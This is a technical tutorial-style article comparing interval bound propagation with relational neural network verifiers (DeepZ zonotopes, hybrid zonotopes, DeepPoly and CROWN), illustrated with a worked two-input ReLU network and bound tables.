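# Relational neural network verifiers: zonotope, DeepPoly and polyhedral bounds, and what they cost compared with interval bounds

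## What a verifier proves and what interval bounds lose

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a given region. The idea comes from software verification, where a proof covers every run of a program rather than the single run that a test covers. A network seldom has a specification for its whole task, because nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat, but narrower properties can be defined exactly. According to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the most studied of these is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer.

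The verifiers that need the least computation keep only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. This method, interval bound propagation (IBP), takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Relational verifiers also track how neurons depend on one another, which gives tighter bounds but takes more time and memory. A network with two inputs is enough to show what intervals lose, which one needs to know to judge whether the tighter bounds are worth the extra time and memory.

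### The robustness claim

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. If an adversary may change each coordinate of the input by at most ε, the possible inputs fill a box of radius ε around the original. The robustness claim is that the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere in that box. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reduce this claim to the sign of the smallest margin over the box, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is robust on the box if the smallest margin is positive, and some permitted change flips the answer if it is negative.

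Testing individual inputs cannot prove that a network is robust. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel would give 2^784 images to test, as *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) points out. A search for the worst input can also miss it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight on which a gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, failed to change the network's answer. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

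A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It may still fail to prove a true property, in which case it returns "unknown". A complete verifier decides every case if it has enough time, ending with either a proof or a genuine counterexample (*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2026).

Exact verification is NP-hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) stated this result for networks with ReLUs (the activation function max(0, x)). *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof and showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and one output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, brute-force enumeration of the regions on which a network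 is linear is essentially the best possible method.

Verification therefore depends heavily on bounds that are sound and incomplete but fast to compute. Complete verifiers need them too. Many use branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones until each can be decided with a bound, and looser bounds require more splits.

Rounding can make a verifier unsound in practice. Singh and colleagues note that Reluplex, for example, is unsound for the floating-point arithmetic that networks use. Interval arithmetic usually avoids this problem with directed rounding, which pushes each bound slightly outward. *InTAct* (2025), which uses intervals to limit how far a network drifts as it learns new tasks, describes directed rounding but treats rounding errors as negligible for its purpose.

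### How intervals pass through a network

Gowal and colleagues give the method in full. Start with a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every input, and rewrite them as a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u - l)/2. An affine layer, which computes Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a bias b, turns these into

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The reason for the absolute values is simple. Input j can move by at most r_j in either direction, so it can shift output i by at most |W_ij| r_j, and in the worst case all the inputs push output i the same way. Centre minus radius is then the new lower bound, and centre plus radius the new upper bound.

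A ReLU is even easier to bound because its output never falls when its input rises, so the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Other increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid, work the same way. Repeating the two steps up to the last layer gives an interval for every score. If the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, the network is robust.

Neither step loses precision on its own. If a neuron's inputs vary independently over their intervals, the formula gives the neuron's exact range. Inputs to the first layer are independent because they are the coordinates of a box. From the second layer on, a neuron's inputs usually aren't independent, because they all depend on the same network inputs.

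### A network small enough to check by hand

Singh and colleagues illustrate their verifier, DeepPoly, on a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [-1, 1]. The network's first two layers are as follows.

| Neuron | Definition | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 - x2 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x5 | ReLU(x3) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
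| x6 | ReLU(x4) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | x5 - x6 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |

The inputs each have centre 0 and radius 1, and all the weights are 1 or -1, so x3 and x4 have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. The ReLUs cut [-2, 2] down to [0, 2], which has centre 1 and radius 1, so in the second layer x7 has centre 2 and radius 2, and x8 has centre 0 and radius 2.

The upper bound of 4 for x7 is twice the true maximum. To reach it, x5 and x6 would both have to equal 2. But x5 = 2 requires x1 = x2 = 1, and then x4 = 0, so x6 = 0. When both ReLUs have positive inputs, their sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2) = 2·x1, and when only one input is positive, the sum is that input alone. In both cases the sum is at most 2. The interval for x8 is exact because its extremes need one of the two neurons at 2 and the other at 0, and some inputs produce those values.

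The pairs (x3, x4) that the network can produce fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2). Two separate intervals can only describe the square around it, which has twice the area. After the ReLUs, the pairs (x5, x6) fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), while the intervals describe a square that also includes the point (2, 2). The bound of 4 comes from that point, which no input can produce.

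This is called the dependency problem. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a new variable. If x lies in [0, 1], then x - x is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [-1, 1]. Albarghouthi implements this as a small network in which one neuron computes -x and the next adds x. In the example above, the error comes from x2, which reaches x7 through x3 with a plus sign and through x4 with a minus sign. *InTAct* distinguishes a related source of error, the wrapping effect, in which interval arithmetic encloses the image of a box at each layer in a larger axis-aligned box, such as the square around the diamond.

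Interval bounds remain loose in proportion to the true range even on small regions. Take a box of radius ε around the point x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0, with ε below 0.25. Both ReLUs then receive only positive inputs and leave them unchanged, so x7 equals 2·x1 and its true range is 1 ± 2ε. Interval propagation puts x3 and x4 in 0.5 ± 2ε and x7 in 1 ± 4ε, which is twice the true width however small ε is. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) states the general rule that, as the radius shrinks, the margin lost according to IBP divided by the true first-order loss tends to a fixed ratio. The numerator of that ratio, 4 in this example, is the sum of the absolute effects of all paths through the network. The denominator, 2 here, is the true sensitivity, in which paths of opposite sign cancel.

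### How the loss compounds with depth

Each layer takes the previous layer's oversized box as its input, so the errors feed on one another. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, make this exact for networks without ReLUs. For weight matrices W1 to WL and an input radius ε, the radii of the smallest box that contains all outputs are

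|WL ··· W1| ε,

while layer-by-layer intervals give

|WL| ··· |W1| ε.

The first expression multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel. The second takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation.

The small network shows how quickly interval bounds can become wider than the true range. Its two layers use the same matrix, and without the ReLUs, applying that matrix twice doubles both inputs. An input radius of 1 therefore becomes 2 after two layers, but interval bounds give a radius of 4. After ten such layers, the true radius is 32 and the interval radius is 1,024.

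Random weights give even looser interval bounds than that matrix, which was an unfavourable example. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the smallest possible radius divided by the interval radius, so 1 means exact bounds. For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights, the ratio of the expected radii falls with the inverse square root of the width between them. At a width of 500 it is about 0.056, which makes the intervals roughly 18 times too wide. Tightness declines exponentially with depth, and their bound puts it below 0.0002 for six layers of that width. Smaller starting weights do not help, because they shrink the smallest possible box and the interval box equally. ReLUs weaken the effect by a factor of about √2 in wide two-layer networks, but in the experiments tightness fell in the same pattern with and without them.

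Ordinary training does not fix this. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, on adversarial examples with ε = 2/255. They measured a tightness of 0.001, meaning the intervals were about a thousand times too wide. This is a local figure, for very small regions around the test inputs. Only networks trained with interval bounds had a tightness close to 1.

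Bounds this loose can fail to prove that a network is robust even when it is. In an illustration by the same researchers, the wrong class's score stays at least 0.3 below the correct one throughout the input region, so the network is robust. Interval propagation shows only that the wrong class's score is at most 0.6 above the correct one, which is not enough to prove robustness.

### Merging the last layer with the comparison

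Part of the loss is avoidable at almost no cost. Comparing two scores means subtracting them, and both depend on the same neurons in the layer before, so the dependency problem strikes once more at the very end. The rest of the network from Singh and colleagues shows it. Two more ReLUs give x9 = ReLU(x7) and x10 = ReLU(x8), and the two output scores are

x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10.

The claim is that x11 always exceeds x12. Interval bounds give x9 the range [0, 4] and x10 the range [0, 2], so x11 is in [1, 7] and x12 is in [0, 2]. From these intervals alone, x11 - x12 could be as low as 1 - 2 = -1, so the proof fails. That value requires x10 to be 0 in one score and 2 in the other.

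If we subtract the formulas before inserting any intervals, the two copies of x10 cancel and x11 - x12 = x9 + 1, which lies in [1, 5]. The lower bound is positive, so plain intervals prove the claim. (The true range is [1, 3].) Singh and colleagues merge the two scores in the same way before DeepPoly proves the claim, so the proof in this example depends on the merging rather than the choice of verifier.

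Gowal and colleagues call this step elision of the last layer. The last layer and the subtraction are both affine, so they always combine into a single affine layer. If w and v are the weights that lead to the two scores, the merged radius is |w - v|r, where separate intervals would give (|w| + |v|)r. The merged radius is never larger, and it is smaller when a neuron's weights to the two scores have the same sign. In Gowal and colleagues' training experiments, the gain was small but consistent.

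Merging helps only as far back as the nearest ReLU. For example, the claim that x7 never exceeds 3 is true, since its real maximum is 2. But x7 is already a plain sum of x5 and x6, so there is nothing left to merge. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 4, which is too loose to prove the claim.

### What a relational bound stores in addition

The merged subtraction succeeds because it keeps the weights on x10 until they can cancel. A relational verifier does the same throughout the network. Besides each neuron's lower and upper bounds, it stores coefficients that relate the neuron to the inputs, earlier neurons or auxiliary variables shared by several neurons. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) describes an early version, in which the bounds are formulas in the inputs. In its worked example, both bounds on the output are x + 2y. The verifier substitutes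 the input ranges only at that point and gets [6, 16], which is exact.

In the box around x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0, storing x3 as x1 + x2 and x4 as x1 - x2 is enough to make the bound on x7 exact, because the sum is 2·x1. On the full region, where both inputs range over [-1, 1], x3 and x4 can each be negative or positive. This makes both ReLUs unstable, and no single linear formula equals max(0, x3) on all of [-2, 2]. The verifier has to enclose the graph of the ReLU in a simpler shape that still relates x5 to x3, and relational methods differ mainly in the shape they use.

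## Zonotopes: neurons that share noise symbols

Zonotope verifiers write each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are variables that can take any value in [-1, 1]. Several neurons can depend on the same symbol. When a later layer adds those neurons, the verifier adds their coefficients on that symbol, so contributions with opposite signs cancel, as they do in the network. The verifier encloses the graph of an unstable ReLU in a slanted strip between two parallel lines.

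### Centre and coefficients

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, define a zonotope by a centre vector c and a matrix G with one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol. The zonotope contains all points

c + Ge, where every entry of e lies in [-1, 1].

For a box of radius ε around an input, each input coordinate has its own symbol, c is the original input, and G has ε on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

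An affine layer turns c + Ge into (Wc + b) + (WG)e. The result is again a zonotope, with centre Wc + b and coefficients WG, and it contains exactly the points that the layer can produce from the old one. To read off the interval of neuron i, the verifier sets each symbol to 1 or -1, whichever pushes the neuron further. This gives

c_i ± (|G_i1| + |G_i2| + ... + |G_in|).

Unlike IBP, a zonotope verifier multiplies the signed matrices and takes absolute values only when it needs an interval. In a network without ReLUs, it therefore computes the smallest possible box, with the radii |WL ··· W1| ε from Mao and colleagues' formula. Apart from rounding, all its errors come from the activation functions.

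### DeepZ's strip around a ReLU

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, the main zonotope verifier, a year before DeepPoly. For a ReLU with input x, DeepZ first computes the interval [l, u] of x. It then handles two cases exactly. If x cannot be negative, the output equals x, so DeepZ copies the coefficients of x. If x cannot be positive, the output is 0.

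If l is negative and u is positive, the graph has a kink at 0, and DeepZ encloses it between two lines of the same slope λ, somewhere between 0 and 1. The lower line can touch the kink, so it is y = λx. The upper line must clear both ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). At the left end this requires a vertical gap of at least -λl between the lines, and at the right end a gap of at least (1 - λ)u. A steeper slope widens the gap needed on the left and narrows the one needed on the right, so the strip is thinnest where the two are equal, at

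λ = u/(u - l).

The output is then

y = λx + μ + μ·e_new, with μ = -ul / (2(u - l)).

The new noise symbol e_new moves y between the lower line and the upper line. Each unstable ReLU needs a new symbol because y's position between these lines depends nonlinearly on x.

Singh and colleagues prove that this strip has the smallest area of any that changes only the output neuron's formula. It isn't necessarily the best choice for the whole network, because a strip's effect there depends on the later weights. They note that minimising the volume of the entire zonotope would take too much computation and would prevent DeepZ from treating each neuron separately. For the sigmoid and tanh, DeepZ uses a strip whose slope is the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. Neither function has a straight section, so each adds a noise symbol at every neuron whose input can vary. To remain sound in floating-point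 arithmetic, DeepZ stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds its ends outward.

### Bounds on the small network

In the small network from the previous section, the inputs x1 and x2 already range over [-1, 1], so they can serve as noise symbols themselves. The first layer gives x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 - x2, both in [-2, 2]. For each ReLU, λ = 2/4 = 0.5 and μ = 4/8 = 0.5, so

x5 = 0.5·x3 + 0.5 + 0.5·e1,

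x6 = 0.5·x4 + 0.5 + 0.5·e2.

In the sum of the two, x2 cancels:

x7 = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2.

The centre is 1 and the coefficients add up to 2, so x7 lies in [-1, 3]. The upper bound improves on the 4 from interval bounds and is just tight enough to prove that x7 never exceeds 3. The lower bound is worse than the interval bound of 0, which is the correct minimum because a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative. DeepZ gives a negative bound because the lower line of its strip falls below zero. When x3 is -2, the strip allows x5 to be as low as -1.

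For the pair (x5, x6), the zonotope is an octagon of area 7. It is larger than the interval square, which has area 4, but it excludes the impossible corner (2, 2). Any zonotope containing the true set must also include points outside it, because the true set is a triangle and so lacks the central symmetry that every zonotope has.

Each method is sound, so the true range lies in both intervals, and an implementation can intersect them. For x7, this gives [0, 3]. The table compares the bounds, including those on the final margin x11 - x12, which must be positive to prove the robustness claim.

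| Quantity | True range | Interval bounds | DeepZ | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [-1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [-1, 3] | [0, 3] |
| x8 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x11 - x12 | [1, 3] | [1, 5] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] |

The margin equals x9 + 1, where x9 = ReLU(x7). Interval bounds capture this only with the merged last layer. DeepZ doesn't need the merge, because both scores contain x10 with the same coefficients on the same noise symbols, so subtracting the scores cancels them. But DeepZ's lower bound on x7 is -1, so it treats the next ReLU as unstable even though x7 is never negative. It then adds another strip, with slope 3/4, which reduces the lower bound on the margin to 0.25. This is still enough for the proof, but it is weaker than the bound from plain intervals. Intersecting the DeepZ and interval bounds on x7 shows that the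 ReLU is stable and avoids the extra strip.

DeepZ does better when fewer ReLUs are unstable. Athavale and colleagues use the same first-layer weights with both inputs in [0, 1], so x3 is never negative and only x4 can change sign. DeepZ's formula then gives [0, 2.5] for x7, while intervals give [0, 3] and the true range is [0, 2]. (Their worked example gets only [0, 3], which is sound but looser than necessary, because it uses 0.5 for μ where the formula gives 0.25.) The zonotope is exact when no ReLUs are unstable, as in the small box around x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.

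### From AI2 to DeepZ

Zonotopes came to neural networks from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis in which an analyser runs a program on shapes that each represent many possible states. Cousot and Cousot introduced the theory in the late 1970s, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes its use in checking aircraft software. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation to neural networks with a procedure that works for boxes, zonotopes and general polyhedra.

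To pass a zonotope through a ReLU, AI2 cuts the zonotope in two where the neuron's input is 0. It leaves the positive part unchanged, sets the neuron to 0 in the negative part, and encloses the two results in a single new zonotope. The parts left by the cut are usually not zonotopes, so AI2 encloses each in a zonotope, which adds points that the network cannot produce. Joining the two results adds more. AI2 repeats this for every neuron in the layer.

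Even with this wasteful step, AI2 proved more properties with zonotopes than with boxes. Gehr and colleagues took ten MNIST images and allowed the bright pixels to become brighter, with six different limits, which gave 60 properties. On a fully connected network with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of them with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the counts were 25 and 35. AI2 can delay some of the rejoining by carrying a set of zonotopes, but carrying 64 at a time raised the MNIST count only from 43 to 45.

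DeepZ replaced the cutting and rejoining with the strip. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, Singh and colleagues found it both faster and much more precise than AI2. It also worked on two far larger networks, with 88,500 and 34,688 hidden neurons, though both had been trained using verifier bounds to make them easier to verify. DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties for each at ε = 0.1, but only 37% for the smaller one at ε = 0.3.

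### Three methods with the same bound

In the 610-neuron experiment, DeepZ had the same precision as Fast-Lin, a verifier introduced by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Their precision matched because both verifiers bound each unstable ReLU with the same two lines, λx below and λ(x - l) above. Fast-Lin works in the opposite direction, however, from an output back to the inputs. To find an upper bound, it replaces each unstable ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative.

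DeepZ's noise symbols lead to the same choice. Suppose the output contains a·y, where y is an unstable ReLU. DeepZ writes this as aλx + aμ + aμ·e_new, whose largest value over e_new is aλx + aμ + |a|μ. Because 2μ = -λl, that equals aλ(x - l) for positive a and aλx for negative a, which are Fast-Lin's two replacements. The coefficient of x is aλ either way because the lines are parallel. Working forwards or backwards therefore gives the same input coefficients and total error. Both methods start with the same input box, so they compute the same l and u in the first layer, then the same strips, and so on through the network.

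Wong and Kolter reached this bound in 2018 through linear programming. They enclosed each ReLU in the tightest convex shape that its input interval allows, then took the dual of the resulting problem, in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound. Solving the dual fully would take a lot of computation, so they set its free variables with a formula. This is equivalent to using a lower line of slope u/(u - l), parallel to the upper one, so it produces the same strip as DeepZ. The three methods still differ in practice. For instance, Singh and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin is not sound in floating-point arithmetic. A method that gives the lower line a different slope will usually produce different bounds.

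### Hybrid zonotopes

Setting λ to 0 makes the strip horizontal, so the output is bounded by [0, u] regardless of the input, as with interval bounds. For l = -2 and u = 2, this rectangle has an area of 8, twice that of DeepZ's strip, but it contains no negative outputs.

In a hybrid zonotope, as *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2020) defines it, each neuron has a centre, coefficients on shared noise symbols, and one error term that belongs to that neuron alone. It is a box if it has no shared symbols and an ordinary zonotope if it has no private error terms. Goubault and Putot introduced the hybrid zonotope for program analysis in 2008, and *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) brought it to network training.

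The hBox variant keeps affine layers exact and replaces each unstable ReLU by the interval [0, u]. This exactness requires the verifier to turn each private error into a new shared symbol before the next layer, since several neurons there may depend on it. In the small network both ReLUs are unstable, so hBox puts x7 in [0, 4], the same range that intervals give. Its bounds become tighter than intervals one layer later. Suppose another neuron computed x7 + x8, which equals 2·x5 and has the true range [0, 4]. Interval bounds add [0, 4] and [-2, 2] to get [-2, 6]. DeepZ gives [-2, 4]. With hBox, x6 cancels and the result is exactly [0, 4].

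hBox is never looser than interval bounds. Its affine layers are exact where those of IBP may not be, and its treatment of an unstable ReLU is the same. DeepZ has no such guarantee, as the lower bound on x7 showed. On the other hand, hBox discards the link between input and output at every unstable ReLU, so it cannot bring the upper bound on x7 below 4.

### Limiting the number of symbols

A zonotope for an MNIST image starts with 784 noise symbols if every pixel can change, and each unstable ReLU adds another. Each neuron may need a coefficient for every symbol introduced so far. Larger input regions make more ReLUs unstable, which is why Singh and colleagues saw DeepZ slow down as ε grew.

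Order reduction replaces a zonotope by a slightly larger one with fewer symbols. Let A be the coefficient matrix for p neurons, and choose p new directions as the columns of an invertible matrix B. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, express each old column of A as a combination of the new directions. They then add up the absolute amounts of each direction over all the old columns. In symbols, the totals are

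d = |B⁻¹A|·1,

where 1 is a vector of ones, and the new coefficient matrix consists of the columns of B, each multiplied by its total. The result contains the old zonotope because no setting of the old symbols can move a point further along a new direction than that total. It has only p symbols, however many the old one had.

Taking absolute values loses some of the relations, as can be seen in the small network. The pair (x7, x8) depends on four symbols: x1, x2, e1 and e2. With the two coordinate axes as the new directions, both totals are 2, and the reduced zonotope is the box [-1, 3] × [-2, 2]. The separate ranges of x7 and x8 are unchanged, but the link between them is lost, so the range of x7 + x8 widens from [-2, 4] to [-3, 5]. The choice of directions matters, and Müller and colleagues use principal component analysis to align the new directions with those in which the old coefficients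 vary most. Mirman and colleagues (2020) use a simpler reduction that keeps the k symbols with the largest total coefficients and moves the rest into each neuron's private error.

Reduction is most useful for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until its output settles. An ordinary zonotope would gain symbols at every repetition, so the total computation would grow with the square of the number of repetitions rather than in proportion to it. The verifier must also check whether a new zonotope lies inside the previous one, which is intractable for general zonotopes in high dimensions but easy for reduced ones. Müller and colleagues combined reduced zonotopes with a box term in a verifier called Craft and tested it on 100 MNIST images at ε = 0.05. On a network with 87 repeated neurons, 75 images withstood an attack. Craft proved 30 of them robust, compared with 24 for the best earlier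 method and none for Craft with the box term alone.

The same experiments show that the smallest strip is not always best. Craft can adjust the slopes λ to suit the property being proved. When Müller and colleagues switched this off and used u/(u - l) throughout, the number of images for which the property was proved fell from 30 to 24.

### Comparing two runs of a network

Ordinary robustness requires a network to give the same answer for all inputs near one given input. Athavale and colleagues use zonotopes to verify a stronger property, global robustness, which covers every pair of nearby inputs in a large region. Some pairs straddle a decision boundary, so no useful classifier can give matching answers within every pair. The property therefore applies only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold.

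Their verifier, TwoSafe, follows two runs of the network at once. For an input coordinate in [0, 1] and a maximum difference of 0.1, it writes the two values as

0.5 + 0.45·s + 0.05·a and 0.5 + 0.45·s + 0.05·b.

The shared symbol s moves both values together, and a and b move them apart by at most 0.1. TwoSafe keeps a separate zonotope for the difference between the runs. Subtracting the two ordinary zonotopes would be too imprecise, because an unstable ReLU adds a different symbol in each run, and those symbols do not cancel even if the runs are identical. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, TwoSafe splits the range of one symbol in half and tries again on each half.

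The earlier verifier for this property had handled networks of at most 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved it for a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, over the whole input region, for differences up to 0.001 and confidence thresholds of 0.6 and above. That network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. For differences up to 0.01, the proof succeeded only at a threshold of 0.99. On a particle classifier with 80 ReLUs, TwoSafe reached the two-hour limit at thresholds of 0.8 and below, even for differences up to 0.001. A weaker version of the property applies only to pairs where the network is confident about both inputs. TwoSafe proved this version in more cases, including for the particle classifier at a threshold of 0.8.

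## DeepPoly and CROWN: one linear bound below and one above each neuron

DeepZ gave x7 a negative lower bound because the two lines of its strip must be parallel. DeepPoly instead bounds each neuron with two linear formulas, one from below and one from above, whose slopes may differ. On the small network, allowing different slopes raises the lower bound of x7 to the correct value of 0 and keeps DeepZ's upper bound of 3. CROWN, which another research group developed at about the same time, uses the same bounds for ReLU networks.

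### The stored bounds and the ReLU rule

For each neuron, DeepPoly stores a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound and a numerical interval [l, u]. Each linear bound is a constant plus a weighted sum of earlier neurons, so tracing the bounds backwards always ends at the inputs. A network with n neurons has 2n linear constraints. Singh and colleagues chose this limit because general polyhedra can need exponentially many.

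For an affine neuron, both linear bounds are simply the neuron's definition, so they are exact. The same is true of a ReLU that cannot change sign. For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output y, the upper bound is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u):

y ≤ u(x - l)/(u - l).

The lower bound is y ≥ λx, where DeepPoly sets λ to either 0 or 1.

The lower line λx would be sound for any slope λ from 0 to 1, because λx is at most 0 when x is negative and at most x otherwise, and these are the ReLU's outputs in the two cases. The upper line is sound because the ReLU is convex, and a convex function never rises above the line segment between two points on its graph.

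To choose between 0 and 1, DeepPoly compares the areas that the two lower lines leave below the upper line. The vertical gap between the lines is -λl at the left end and (1 - λ)u at the right end, so the area is

(u - l)(u - λ(u + l))/2.

This expression is linear in λ, so the smallest area for slopes from 0 to 1 is at one of the two ends. Slope 1 gives the smaller area if u is greater than -l, and slope 0 does if u is less than -l. DeepPoly therefore uses the input itself as the lower bound when the input range is mostly positive, and zero when it is mostly negative. DeepZ's slope also lies between 0 and 1, so DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's. For an input in [-1, 3], DeepZ's strip has area 3 and DeepPoly's triangle has area 2.

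With slope 1, the lower bound y ≥ x permits values as low as l, so DeepPoly records l as the neuron's numerical lower bound, even though a ReLU's output cannot be negative. Singh and colleagues require the numerical interval to contain everything the linear bounds allow, and their later steps rely on this. The slope also jumps from 0 to 1 as u passes -l, which causes problems in training.

### Back-substitution

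The ReLU rule needs the numbers l and u for each ReLU's input. DeepPoly computes them by back-substitution, which works as follows for an upper bound:

1. Write the neuron as a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its linear upper bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its linear lower bound.
3. Collect the terms, so that coefficients on the same neuron add up or cancel.
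4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only inputs remain.
5. Set each input to the end of its interval that makes the result largest.

For a lower bound, the upper and lower bounds swap roles, and step 5 minimizes the result. In both cases, a positive coefficient takes the bound on the same side and a negative coefficient takes the opposite one, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

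DeepPoly works from the first layer to the last because the lines that bound a ReLU depend on the range of its input. It runs a separate back-substitution for every neuron, so the computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

In the small network, x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 - x2 both range over [-2, 2]. The two candidate areas are equal here, and DeepPoly uses slope 0 in a tie:

0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1,

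0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1.

Both neurons have coefficient 1 in x7 = x5 + x6, so the upper bound uses both upper lines:

x7 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2

= 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 - x2) + 2

= x1 + 2

≤ 3.

The lower bound is 0 + 0, so x7 lies in [0, 3]. For x8 = x5 - x6, the coefficient of x6 is negative, so the upper bound combines the upper line of x5 with the lower line of x6. This gives 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is at most 2. The lower bound is -2 by the same reasoning.

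Since x7 cannot be negative, the next ReLU is stable and x9 equals x7. The margin x11 - x12 is x9 + 1, so it lies in [1, 4], which proves the robustness claim. An implementation that intersects DeepZ's bounds with interval bounds gets all of the same bounds.

Replacing exact terms with looser ones can improve a bound. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, by Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), describes this as a trade-off. Each substitution loosens the formula but puts it in terms of earlier neurons, whose joint range is known more exactly. In the example, inserting the intervals of x5 and x6 straight away gives x7 ≤ 4. Going back one step to x3 and x4 and inserting their intervals still gives 4. Only the step to the inputs cancels x2 and lowers the bound to 3. Singh and colleagues point out that a verifier can stop the substitution early, which saves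 time but gives looser bounds.

### Why DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound

An unstable ReLU satisfies both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and keeping both would describe it more precisely than keeping either one. The difficulty comes with substitution. If x5 and x6 each had two lower bounds, x7 would have four:

0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4.

Each additional term with a positive coefficient doubles the number of lower bounds, so a neuron that adds up p unstable ReLUs with positive coefficients gets 2^p of them. Terms with negative coefficients multiply its upper bounds in the same way. Thirty terms of the same sign would give a single neuron more than a billion combinations, and the next layer would combine these further. A linear programming solver can use both lower bounds of each ReLU without listing the combinations, but it takes much longer.

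### CROWN and the tie

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which writes the same procedure as a product of matrices. CROWN starts from an output and multiplies by the last weight matrix. It then multiplies each entry by the slope of the upper or lower line, depending on the entry's sign, and continues with the preceding layer's weight matrix. This performs back-substitution for a whole layer at a time. CROWN also sets the lower line's slope to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines.

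CROWN's last step also covers input regions other than boxes. Suppose the inputs lie within distance ε of x0 in the p-norm, and back-substitution has produced the formula a·x + b. Its largest value is then

a·x0 + b + ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For a box, q is 1, so ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

If the lower line has the slope u/(u - l), CROWN reduces to Fast-Lin, which gives the same bounds as DeepZ. Zhang and colleagues could therefore measure the effect of choosing the slope freely by comparing the largest ε for which each verifier proved that an image could not be mistaken for a chosen wrong class. With box-shaped regions, CROWN's average ε was 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. CROWN took a little more than twice as long as Fast-Lin on the MNIST network and a little less than twice as long on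 the CIFAR-10 network.

When u equals -l, DeepPoly uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1. This one difference between the two verifiers rarely matters, but it does in the small network. With slope 1, the lower bound on x7 is x3 + x4 = 2·x1, which can be as low as -2. The next ReLU then appears unstable, with an input in [-2, 3], and also gets slope 1. The lower bound on the margin becomes -1, so the proof fails.

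| Quantity | True range | Interval bounds | DeepZ | DeepPoly (slope 0 in a tie) | CROWN (slope 1 in a tie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [-1, 2] | [0, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [-1, 3] | [0, 3] | [-2, 3] |
| x8 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] | [-3, 3] |
| x11 - x12 | [1, 3] | [1, 5] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] | [-1, 4] |

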